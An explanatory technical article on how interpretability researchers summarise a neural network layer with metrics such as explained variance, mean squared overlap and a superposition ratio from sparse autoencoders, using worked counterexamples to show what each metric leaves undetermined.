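# Validating multi-metric summaries of neural network representations

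## What a panel of representation metrics measures

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network has learned by examining its internal values as well as its outputs. A network processes its input in layers, and a single layer of even a small language model produces hundreds of values for each fragment of text. Researchers therefore summarise a layer with a few statistics, such as how many properties of the input it represents, how much the representations of those properties interfere with each other, and how accurately the original values can be reconstructed from a simpler description. A panel is a fixed set of such statistics reported together. Readers need to know what each statistic measures before they can judge whether to trust the panel.

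### Activations, features and neurons

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input. In a layer with 512 neurons, the activation has one entry per neuron and corresponds to an arrow in 512-dimensional space. The layer's representation is the way these arrows vary from input to input.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to any of them, but it does adopt the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in activation space. For example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender had a direction. When several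 features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

Some neurons correspond to a single feature, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and superposition is the leading explanation for them.

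### Superposition and interference

Superposition means representing more features than the layer has dimensions. An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

The idea has relatives in neuroscience and in the mathematics of compressed sensing. What Elhage and colleagues added was a network small enough for anyone to see it happen. They invented the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature, and each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

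h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Column i of W is the direction the network uses to represent feature i, so we can read the whole representation from the weights.

When a network has two dimensions to represent five features, the result depends on the features' sparsity, or how rarely they are active. If they are always active, the network represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. If they are rarely active, it represents all five, with their directions spread out as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions, keeping the most important ones, at any sparsity.

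Storing two features in one dimension can produce less error than storing only one of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show this with an example in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores them in opposite directions, so the single hidden number is h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads a positive h as the first feature, a negative h as the second, and zero as neither. It makes an error only when both features are present, because they cancel and it reads both as absent. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². If the dimension stores only the first feature and the decoder always reads the second as absent, the expected squared error is p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below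 one half. For features present 5% of the time, the error drops from 0.05 to 0.005.

The price of sharing is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose that someone reads feature i by taking the inner product of the activation with its direction wᵢ. The result splits in two:

wᵢ · h = (wᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

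The first term is the signal. The second is cross-talk from every other active feature, in proportion to its overlap with feature i. In a regular pentagon of unit-length directions, each direction has an inner product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two directions further round. So if only a neighbour is active, at strength 1, the readout for feature i shows 0.31 when it ought to show nothing. A negative bias can cut that off, and the ReLU deletes the −0.81 for free. The trouble starts when several features are active together, which is why superposition needs sparsity. (Overlap can also help. As *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows, features that tend to occur together can have their directions arranged so that the cross-talk reinforces the signal.)

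Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though people often treat them as proof. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe a hypothetical network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for the first feature alone and about 0.7 if it fires for the first or the second, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition. Measuring superposition therefore requires examining the directions of features as well as the responses of individual neurons.

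### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the toy models, the feature directions are the columns of W. For a language model, nobody has a list of the features or their directions. The usual substitute is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the language model's activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) divides an SAE into an encoder, a decoder and a training loss.

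The encoder takes an activation x with N entries, multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The output z has D entries, where D is normally several times N. Training pushes most of them to zero on any one input, and so z is a sparse code. Each of the D entries is a latent. The decoder then turns the code back into an activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

This amounts to taking one column of W_dec for each active latent, scaling it by how active the latent is, and adding up the results. The columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

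‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

averaged over a great many activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the activation and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term charges for activity, at a rate λ that the researcher picks. With no charge, the SAE could rebuild its input perfectly well without separating anything from anything. With too high a charge, it silences latents that it needs and the reconstruction suffers. Some later designs drop the charge and simply keep the K largest entries of the code. Either way, the average number of latents active on one input goes by the name of L0.

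That loss does not measure meaning. The hope is that if a layer really does add up a few sparse features on each input, the lowest-loss way to rebuild its activations will be to find those features. Bricken and colleagues tested this on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. One of their latents responds to Arabic script more selectively than any single neuron does. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where this latent is active, and 98% of the places where it is strongly active.

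Even this latent has gaps. In the examples the researchers sampled, it failed to fire five times on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired each time. One could call this a single feature spread over two latents, or two closely related features. Many papers use the word "feature" for both the thing in the network and the entry in the dictionary. It is safer to distinguish the two, because a latent has a direction and a rule for when it fires but may not match a feature in the network.

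### The three formulas

Explained variance measures how well the dictionary rebuilds the activations. Writing x̄ for the average activation,

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

*ProtSAE* (2025), a paper on protein language models, calls the fraction on the right normalised squared error. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation.

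For interference, the panel uses the squared overlaps between feature directions. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, scale k directions to length 1, so that the inner product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them, and average the squares over all pairs:

mean squared overlap = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ (ŵᵢ · ŵⱼ)²

The result is 0 when all directions are at right angles and 1 when they all lie on one line. Squaring discards the sign, so opposite directions count as much as identical ones. Random directions in d dimensions give 1/d on average, and when k exceeds d, the result cannot be lower than (k − d)/(d(k − 1)). For the pentagon, half of the squared cosines are about 0.095 and half are about 0.655, so the result is 0.375. This is the lower limit for five directions in a plane, where random directions would give 0.5 on average.

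Elhage and colleagues used a version for single features. It sums the squared overlaps between feature i and every other feature, without averaging and without scaling the other features to length 1. Zero means that the feature has a dimension to itself. A value of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate its readout as strongly as the feature itself can. Both versions describe only geometry, and the actual interference also depends on which features are active together.

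The third number, the superposition ratio, is the newest. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compute it from an SAE's activity. They run the SAE over a large sample of inputs, add up how active each latent was, and divide by the total for all latents, which gives each latent a share pᵢ. The shares add up to 1, so one can take their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread:

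H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = exp(H(p))

ψ = F / N

F is the number of effective features, and N is the number of neurons. F is the exponential of the entropy, so it equals the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy as the actual latents.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has four latents, whose shares of the activity are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The four terms of the entropy are 0.347, 0.347, 0.260 and 0.260, which add up to 1.213. F is the exponential of that sum, about 3.36, and dividing by the two neurons gives a ψ of 1.68. Counting the latents would give 4 and a ratio of 2, and F would also be 4 if the four shares were equal. If one latent took 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, F would fall to about 1.18 and ψ to 0.59, although all four latents would still be firing.

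Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference. On that reading, a layer with ψ = 1 has exactly as many neurons as it needs to avoid interference, and a layer with ψ = 2 behaves like an interference-free layer twice its width. The arithmetic alone does not establish this interpretation, and they tested it on toy models.

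### Which numbers need the true features

Explained variance measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations an SAE's reconstructions capture. Computing it requires only the activations and the SAE, not knowledge of the true features. A different SAE on the same layer will generally give a different value.

Mean squared overlap is computed over a chosen set of directions. In a toy model, these are the columns of W. In a trained network, the obvious candidates are the columns of the SAE's decoder, but the metric then measures overlaps within the dictionary, and describes the network's features only as far as the dictionary matches them. Pertl and colleagues instead use concepts they labelled in advance, such as whether a graph contains a triangle, and take as the direction either the average activation for a class or the weights of a simple classifier trained to detect the concept.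 Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treat each token in a language model's vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) as a feature and take its direction from the model's output weights. They found that mean squared overlap falls roughly as one over the model's width across four model families, as it does for random directions.

The 2022 measure of superposition was based on weights. A feature's column in the weight matrix W has a length of about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it ignores it. The sum of all the squared weights is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing it by the number of neurons, N, gives features per neuron. This measure requires the true W, and Bereska and colleagues object that multiplying the weights by a constant changes the result. Their measure, ψ, doesn't require the true features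 because it uses SAE latents instead.

On a real network, a researcher takes all three numbers from one SAE, so a flaw in that SAE can affect the whole panel at once.

### What papers report

There is no standard panel. The combination of metrics varies between papers and mostly depends on what the authors were trying to improve.

People who build SAEs tend to report L0 alongside a measure of fidelity. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses loss recovered, which measures how much worse the language model's predictions become when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%. The paper acknowledges that these two metrics don't fully capture SAE quality, and adds a manual inspection of latents. *ProtSAE* reports L0, loss recovered and normalised squared error.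 Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single metric that could serve the purpose test loss serves elsewhere in machine learning. They found none satisfactory, and instead combined manual inspection, how often latents fire, reconstruction loss, and tests on toy models.

Later work added more metrics. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) groups eight metrics into four categories: concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and disentanglement (whether separate concepts get separate latents). *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports five of these metrics, including explained variance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, compares explained variance with two scores for how well the latents match those features, at several levels of L0.

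Papers about superposition itself report different metrics. The toy-model part of the work by Liu and colleagues comes closest to the three-number panel. It gives the fraction of features represented (those whose direction has a length above one half), the mean squared overlap and the reconstruction loss. Pertl and colleagues report a superposition index, which is the number of concepts divided by the number of directions effectively in use, and an overlap score that is 0 for the best possible packing and 1 for random directions. They report no reconstruction error. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), a small study of toy networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, combines squared weight per neuron with the number of features dropped and an interference score.

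"Superposition" can be a ratio of busy latents to neurons in one paper, a ratio of labelled concepts to directions in another, and a share of known features in a third. A value of 1.5 in the first paper therefore can't be compared directly with 1.5 in the second.

### A panel for one layer

Suppose that a researcher trains an SAE on one layer of a language model and publishes three numbers, all computed with that SAE:

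| Metric | Value |
|---|---|
| Superposition ratio ψ | 1.8 |
| Mean squared overlap | 0.02 |
| Explained variance | 0.85 |

The example is hypothetical, but its values are not unusual. If the layer had 512 neurons, ψ = 1.8 would mean about 922 effective features. An overlap of 0.02 corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.14, or an angle of about 82 degrees, which is close to a right angle. Whether that overlap is low depends on the number of dimensions. Random directions would also have an overlap of 0.02 in 50 dimensions, but only about 0.002 in 512 dimensions, a tenth of the example's value. An explained variance of 0.85 means that the squared error is 15% of the variance.

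These metrics are easy to overinterpret. The figure of 1.8 is the number of latents per neuron, weighted by how active the latents are, and may differ from the number of features the layer holds. The small overlap does not establish that these features barely interfere with one another. The figure of 0.85 means that the dictionary accounts for 85% of the variance in the layer's activations, but the remaining 15% is not necessarily noise, because a property that hardly changes the activation could still matter a great deal to the output.

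People also want to use the panel to draw conclusions about the network. If a second layer has ψ = 1.5, they will want to call it less crowded than the first. If they plan to edit the network, they will want to infer that switching off one latent removes one concept and changes nothing else. The most ambitious conclusion is that the three numbers describe a layer completely, so that two layers with the same panel have learned the same kind of representation.

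### Reliability and validity

People who design tests and questionnaires have terms for what such conclusions require. We can illustrate these terms with someone who buys a bathroom scale to track body fat.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If the owner steps on the scale five times in a row and reads 80 kilograms each time, the scale is reliable. The panel's ψ would be reliable if training a new SAE from a different random starting point again gave a value close to 1.8.

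Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property that its users say it measures. A scale has poor construct validity as a measure of body fat, because a rower and an office worker of the same height can both weigh 80 kilograms with very different amounts of fat, and repeated weighing won't reveal the difference. Shi and colleagues make the same point about SAE metrics: repeating a measurement gives an estimate of its noise, but a metric with little noise may still fail to track whether the SAE has recovered the features. Validity is easier to judge when the property is stated explicitly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, defines SAE quality as the degree to which the directions of latents align with semantically meaningful features.

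Convergent validity means that different metrics of the same property agree. If the scale really tracked fat, people with high readings on it would also have thicker skinfolds when measured with calipers.

Discriminant validity means that metrics of different properties give distinguishable results. If a body-fat scale's readings tracked height as closely as fat, it would be a poor measure of fat specifically. Likewise, if ψ and explained variance always rose and fell together from layer to layer, a panel with both would provide little more information than a panel with one.

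Predictive validity is the degree to which a metric predicts an outcome not used to compute it. For the scale, the outcome might be whether its owner develops diabetes ten years later, and for the panel, how the network's answers change when someone switches off a latent.

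## Mathematical analysis: what the numbers leave undetermined

Algebra can show that a panel is incomplete without an experiment. It is enough to construct two layers that differ in a way researchers care about but have the same value for a number in the panel. Such constructions exist for all three numbers, and most need only two to five features in one or two dimensions.

### What reaches a readout

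Suppose that a layer represents d features in m dimensions, and that feature i has direction wᵢ and value fᵢ. Real activations also contain something that the sum of features leaves out, so

h = Σⱼ fⱼ wⱼ + ξ

where ξ is the leftover. If the directions come from an SAE, ξ is the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. To read feature i, someone takes the inner product of h with a readout direction vᵢ, which may differ from the feature's own direction. Shi and colleagues split the result into three terms:

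vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ · ξ

These are the signal, the cross-talk and the contribution of the residual, none of which the panel measures directly. Mean squared overlap uses the products wᵢ · wⱼ, whereas cross-talk depends on vᵢ · wⱼ and on which features are active together. Explained variance gives the average size of ξ but not its direction, so all of the residual might affect the readout of feature i, or none of it might. The formula for ψ also contains no directions.

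### The overlap that geometry forces

Some overlap is unavoidable once d exceeds m, and the minimum has an exact formula. Let every direction have length 1, and let G be the d-by-d matrix with wᵢ · wⱼ in row i and column j. Each diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal sums to d. The eigenvalues of G have the same sum, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions.

The squares of all the entries in G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If m numbers have a fixed total of d, the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals d/m, which gives m × (d/m)² = d²/m. The diagonal accounts for d of this. Subtracting it leaves

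Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5, which the pentagon meets exactly. If we count each pair in both orders, the pentagon's squared cosines add up to 10 × 0.0955 + 10 × 0.6545 = 7.5, which is 20 times the mean of 0.375 given earlier.

Very different layouts can reach the same minimum total squared overlap. For four features in a plane, the minimum is 4. One layout points them north, south, east and west, and another points two north and two east. Both reach this minimum, with a mean squared overlap of one third. A decoder with a ReLU can identify whichever single feature is active in the first layout, but in the second, the two north-pointing features produce identical activations, so no decoder can tell which of them is present.

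An average also hides how the overlap is distributed among the features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a measure for single features, called capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and falls as others overlap with it. The capacities of all the features add up to at most m. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 2/5, so the five use up the two dimensions exactly.

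*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Each hand-game feature has a capacity of 2/3, and each coin feature has a capacity of 1/2. The mean squared overlap is 0.175, close to the minimum of 0.167 for five directions in three dimensions. This average alone does not show that the coin features never interfere with the hand-game features.

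Width alone doesn't determine these capacities either. In the toy model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity*, the most important features get a full dimension each and the least important get none. Shi and colleagues report that a feature f of intermediate importance can share dimensions only if the average of f⁴, divided by the square of the average of f², exceeds 3, which is the ratio for a normal distribution. If f equals 1 or −1 equally often on a fraction p of inputs and 0 otherwise, this ratio is 1/p, so f can share dimensions only if it is active on less than a third of inputs.

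### One set of directions, several decoders

The error caused by overlap depends on how the activations are decoded. Suppose the pentagon's five features vary independently around zero, each with variance 1. Reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5, which is worse than the error of 5 from always estimating zero. Shrinking every readout direction to 40% of its length reduces the error to 3, the lowest any linear readout can achieve. The feature directions are the same in all three cases, so the overlap statistic is too.

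A non-linear decoder can change the result more drastically. In the earlier example, two features are stored in opposite directions in one dimension, so h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually score recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p).

The decoder from that example amounts to reading f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), with an expected squared error of p² for each feature. Therefore

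R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

This is about 0.95 for features active 5% of the time and 0.99 for features active 1% of the time. It approaches 1 as features become rarer.

For a linear decoder, the best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so

R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

The p cancels, so the linear decoder stays at one half however rare the features become. A researcher who tested this layer with a linear probe might conclude that it stores both features badly, even though a ReLU could recover them almost perfectly.

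The amount of superposition therefore depends on the decoder. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* defines a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and some decoder recovers them all to a stated accuracy. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the size of the largest such set divided by the number of dimensions. For two rare features in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder, but with a linear decoder it is 0 for any required R² above one half.

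The gap is just as wide in a network trained on real text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* examines an 800-dimensional autoencoder trained to record which common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. At an R² threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder can read 522 of the words in superposition, and another 4,073 need a non-linear decoder. That is about 0.65 words per dimension with a linear decoder and 5.7 if we also allow non-linear ones.

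Theory suggests that this gap grows with the number of features active at once. If up to k features can be active, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k² to recover every combination. A width roughly proportional to k is enough for a decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of each activation. In both cases, the width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features.

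If a layer represents three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a ReLU decoder can exactly recover any one of them that is active alone, at any strength. When all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is identical to that of an empty input and no decoder can distinguish the two. The mean squared overlap is 0.25 in both cases. Whether this geometry works depends on whether the three features ever occur together, which the overlap statistic does not measure.

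### Mixed neurons without overlapping features

The 45-degree rotation from the previous section leaves both neurons responding to both features. The features' directions become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with an inner product of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The same holds for any rotation R and any set of directions W:

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

Every inner product stays the same, so the features overlap exactly as much as before. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that a layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that correspond to several features. But finding such neurons doesn't show that features outnumber neurons, because they can also appear in a layer with more than enough neurons for its features, for instance when random initialisation happens to put several features on one neuron and training leaves them there.

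Rotation doesn't change mean squared overlap, which is a strength. Explained variance and ψ also stay the same if we rotate the activations and the dictionary together, so the panel can't distinguish a layer whose features line up with neurons from a rotated copy whose features don't. That difference would matter a lot to someone who plans to edit a network by switching off neurons.

### Counterexamples to ψ

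A layer with two neurons and three features is a counterexample to the claim by Bereska and colleagues that superposition begins only above ψ = 1. Suppose an SAE finds all three features perfectly, with one latent for each, and their shares of the total activity are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.394, so F is about 1.48 and ψ about 0.74. On their interpretation, the layer has no superposition. But three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so at least two of the features must overlap.

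If the three shares were equal and the directions unchanged, ψ would be 1.5. If we then moved the three directions close together, ψ would still be 1.5, although the interference would be much worse.

The interpretation rests on Shannon's source coding theorem, which gives the minimum average length for encoding symbols that occur with different frequencies. Rare symbols add little to that average. This is a sensible way to count symbols, but a feature's rarity doesn't make its direction perpendicular to the others. One could defend the value of 0.74 by arguing that the two minor features do so little that their interference hardly matters. In that case, ψ would measure how concentrated the activity is, and a value below 1 wouldn't show that every feature has its own dimension.

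The measure can also overestimate superposition. If two neurons represent two features at right angles, each with half of the activity, F is 2 and ψ is 1, as it should be. If the SAE then splits one of the features into four latents, each of which fires on a quarter of that feature's occurrences, the shares become 0.5 and four times 0.125. F rises to 4 and ψ to 2, although the network hasn't changed and has no superposition. In general, splitting a latent with share p into k equal parts multiplies F by kᵖ.

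Bereska and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their own test on a small network, F kept growing with dictionary size when the penalty on activity was weak, which they attribute to splitting. F leveled off under a stronger penalty. They recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not treating F as a literal count. This is good advice, but it works only if the SAE splits features to a similar extent in both networks, which can't be confirmed from the panel.

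### Relabelling the pentagon

Suppose the five features in the pentagon are French text, legal language, computer code, sarcasm and recipes, all equally common and equally strong. If the direction for French text represented recipes instead, and vice versa, the five directions would stay the same.

Ivanov and colleagues show that relabelling the latents multiplies W by a permutation matrix P, which only reorders its columns. The table of inner products becomes PᵀWᵀWP, which has the same entries in a different order, and WWᵀ stays the same because PPᵀ is the identity. Mean squared overlap is an average over all pairs, so it doesn't change. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the shares, so ψ stays the same too. The explained variance is also unchanged if the latents keep the same activity.

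We could even replace all five concepts with five others that have the same statistics, and the three numbers would not change. The panel therefore doesn't identify which concepts a layer stores. It also doesn't show which of them the network uses, because all three numbers are computed from the activations of a single layer. They would be the same whether the next layer relied on all five features or ignored four of them.

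The labels do affect the interference, though. Five features can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 ways, counting only which features are neighbours. If French text and recipes often occur together, their interference will depend heavily on whether they are neighbours (an inner product of 0.31) or not (−0.81). The mean squared overlap is still 0.375 for all 12 arrangements.

### Why a good reconstruction does not identify the directions

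So far we have mostly assumed that we know the true directions. With a real network, we have to get them from an SAE. The usual evidence that the SAE has found them, that it reconstructs the activations well, is weaker than it seems.

An SAE can reconstruct every activation perfectly without having learned anything. For example, an SAE for a layer with 512 neurons could use 512 perpendicular axes chosen at random. For each axis q, it has one latent that reads and writes along q and another that reads and writes along −q. Since ReLU(q · x) − ReLU(−q · x) = q · x, each pair reconstructs the activation's component along its axis, and the 512 pairs together reconstruct the whole activation. The explained variance is 1, the mean squared overlap is 1/1023 (about 0.001), and ψ is 2 if activity is spread evenly over the latents. These results look like an improvement on the previous section's hypothetical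 panel, which had an explained variance of 0.85, a mean squared overlap of 0.02 and a ψ of 1.8.

The problem shows up in L0, because this SAE uses 512 latents on every input and a useful one would use far fewer. The three-number panel omits L0, so a reader couldn't detect the problem from it.

Requiring sparsity rules out this trick, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the case where features are so rare that they almost always occur alone. The reconstruction loss is then essentially zero whenever

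wᵢ = W_dec σ(W_enc wᵢ)

for every feature i, where σ is the SAE's activation function. The condition requires each feature's direction to survive the trip through the SAE. It doesn't require any latent to match a feature. When there are more latents than features, the equations have many solutions, and in an artificial test with four known directions, the researchers found one with almost no loss and no correct directions. Their loss counts only reconstruction, so an explicit charge for activity could exclude some of these solutions.

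Training can also get stuck before it reaches the best solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features and two latents, where one latent fires for both features and the other never fires. Changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone gives no immediate improvement, even though a perfect solution exists.

An SAE with the correct feature directions can still output the wrong feature values. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, consider three features in two dimensions. One lies along the first axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the correct directions outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which shrinks the strongest feature to a fifth of its true value and loses the third entirely. These outputs still decode to (0.5, 0.2), so the reconstruction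 error is zero.

The SAE's loss compares the original activations with their reconstructions. Measuring the error in the features would require already knowing the features. Cui and colleagues prove that errors in the features disappear when features become extremely rare, so that almost every input has at most one. Under that condition, and if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features and no two features have a positive overlap, the optimal solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. Language is unlikely to be that sparse, because a single sentence can be in French, about cooking, and sarcastic.

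*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a classical condition under which sparse explanations are unique when the dictionary is known. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is more than 2s, no activation has two different explanations that each use at most s columns. In the pentagon, any two directions are independent but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only inputs with one active feature. Finding an unknown dictionary is harder, because many dictionaries can give the same reconstruction and identifying the true one requires strong assumptions about its structure.

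Some ambiguities come from the data, and better training can't remove them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If two features with directions w₁ and w₂ always have the same value f, they contribute only f(w₁ + w₂) to the activation, so any two directions with the same sum fit equally well.

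The design of SAEs can make the true dictionary harder to recover. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that because a ReLU allows only positive activity, an SAE needs two latents with opposite directions for each concept that can take positive or negative values. These near-duplicates break the conditions under which classical theory guarantees recovery. The paper also notes that consistency across training runs is a minimum requirement, since a method that gives a substantially different dictionary when the SAE is retrained can't be reliably recovering the true one.

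On the positive side, Shi and colleagues cite a proof that one variant of the SAE recovers the true features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. To apply the proof to a language model, someone would have to show that its activations follow that statistical model closely enough, and a high explained variance doesn't show this.

### Is overlap a cost?

Even if we know the true directions, it isn't obvious whether a high overlap is bad. Elhage and colleagues treat interference as an unwanted side effect of compression that a network has to filter out. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study how superposition affects a network's weights. They have come to regard the resulting "interference weights" as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, not just on one example.

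*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that this picture is incomplete because it assumes that features are uncorrelated. Suppose that two features always have the same value f, and that the network stores both in one dimension with a weight of 0.71. The readout for the first feature is 0.5f from its own signal plus 0.5f of cross-talk from the second, which adds up to f. The error is zero, even though the squared overlap is 1, the worst possible score. If the two features were independent, the same weights would give a wrong readout whenever their values differed.

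The argument extends beyond perfect correlation to any set of features whose values vary along at most m independent directions. A linear autoencoder can arrange these features so that cross-talk supplies exactly the missing part of each signal. This arrangement also needs smaller weights, with a sum of squares of about m, compared with about d if each feature keeps its full length and a ReLU removes the interference. Developers of language models commonly penalise large weights in training, which therefore favours the arrangement with helpful cross-talk.

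The paper's autoencoders for Wikipedia passages cover the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. The word "Beatles" has an R² above 0.5 on ordinary passages, but close to zero when it is the only word in the input. In 81% of the passages that contain it, the other words improve its reconstruction. The ReLU is still useful because it suppresses "Beatles" in similar passages where the word doesn't occur.

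The same kind of autoencoder arranges the months of the year in a circle. The months also form a circle in the statistics of the text, where January appears with February more often than with August. No two months are at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovers them with an R² of 0.98. How much a network relies on such structure depends on its width. In a test with 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, and in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten.

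This is good evidence that overlap can help, at least in a small autoencoder whose features the researchers chose. They acknowledge that their setup is much simpler than a language model and that they have no full theory of when each arrangement works better. The result doesn't refute Olah and colleagues, because overlap might make a network more accurate on typical text and still make its weights harder for people to understand.

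Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that overlap encodes how concepts combine. "Surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis", and Claflin suggests that a network stores such relations in the same space as the concepts. To test this, Claflin trained an SAE on a three-billion-parameter language model, with an extra component that adds corrections based on combinations of latents. The reconstruction error was 41.3% lower than for an ordinary SAE.

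The detailed results support this hypothesis less strongly than the headline figure does. The extra component has a linear part, which adds a weighted sum of latents, and a non-linear part, which multiplies latents together. Only the non-linear part can represent a relation beyond the sum of two concepts. Claflin also measured how far the language model's predictions shift when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The linear part alone reduced this shift by 50.9%, and both parts together reduced it by 51.9%. In an earlier version that trained the SAE first, the linear part accounted for 95.5% of the correction, and Claflin accepts that a much larger SAE might have learned some of it.

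Claflin's experiment tests the claim about overlap more directly. If overlapping directions were storing relations, we would expect the overlap to shrink once a separate component could store them instead. Claflin found that, with such a component, the latents were about as close to perpendicular as in the ordinary SAE. The experiment suggests that SAEs miss some structure, but not that the network stores that structure in the overlap.

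Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions merely because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, from features that share them because they are related, such as the days of the week. Both kinds of sharing raise the mean squared overlap, so the 0.02 in our hypothetical panel could come from clusters of related features that support one another or from unrelated features that happen to be crowded together. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know which features are active at the same time, and none of the three numbers measures that.

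## Experiments in which the true features are known

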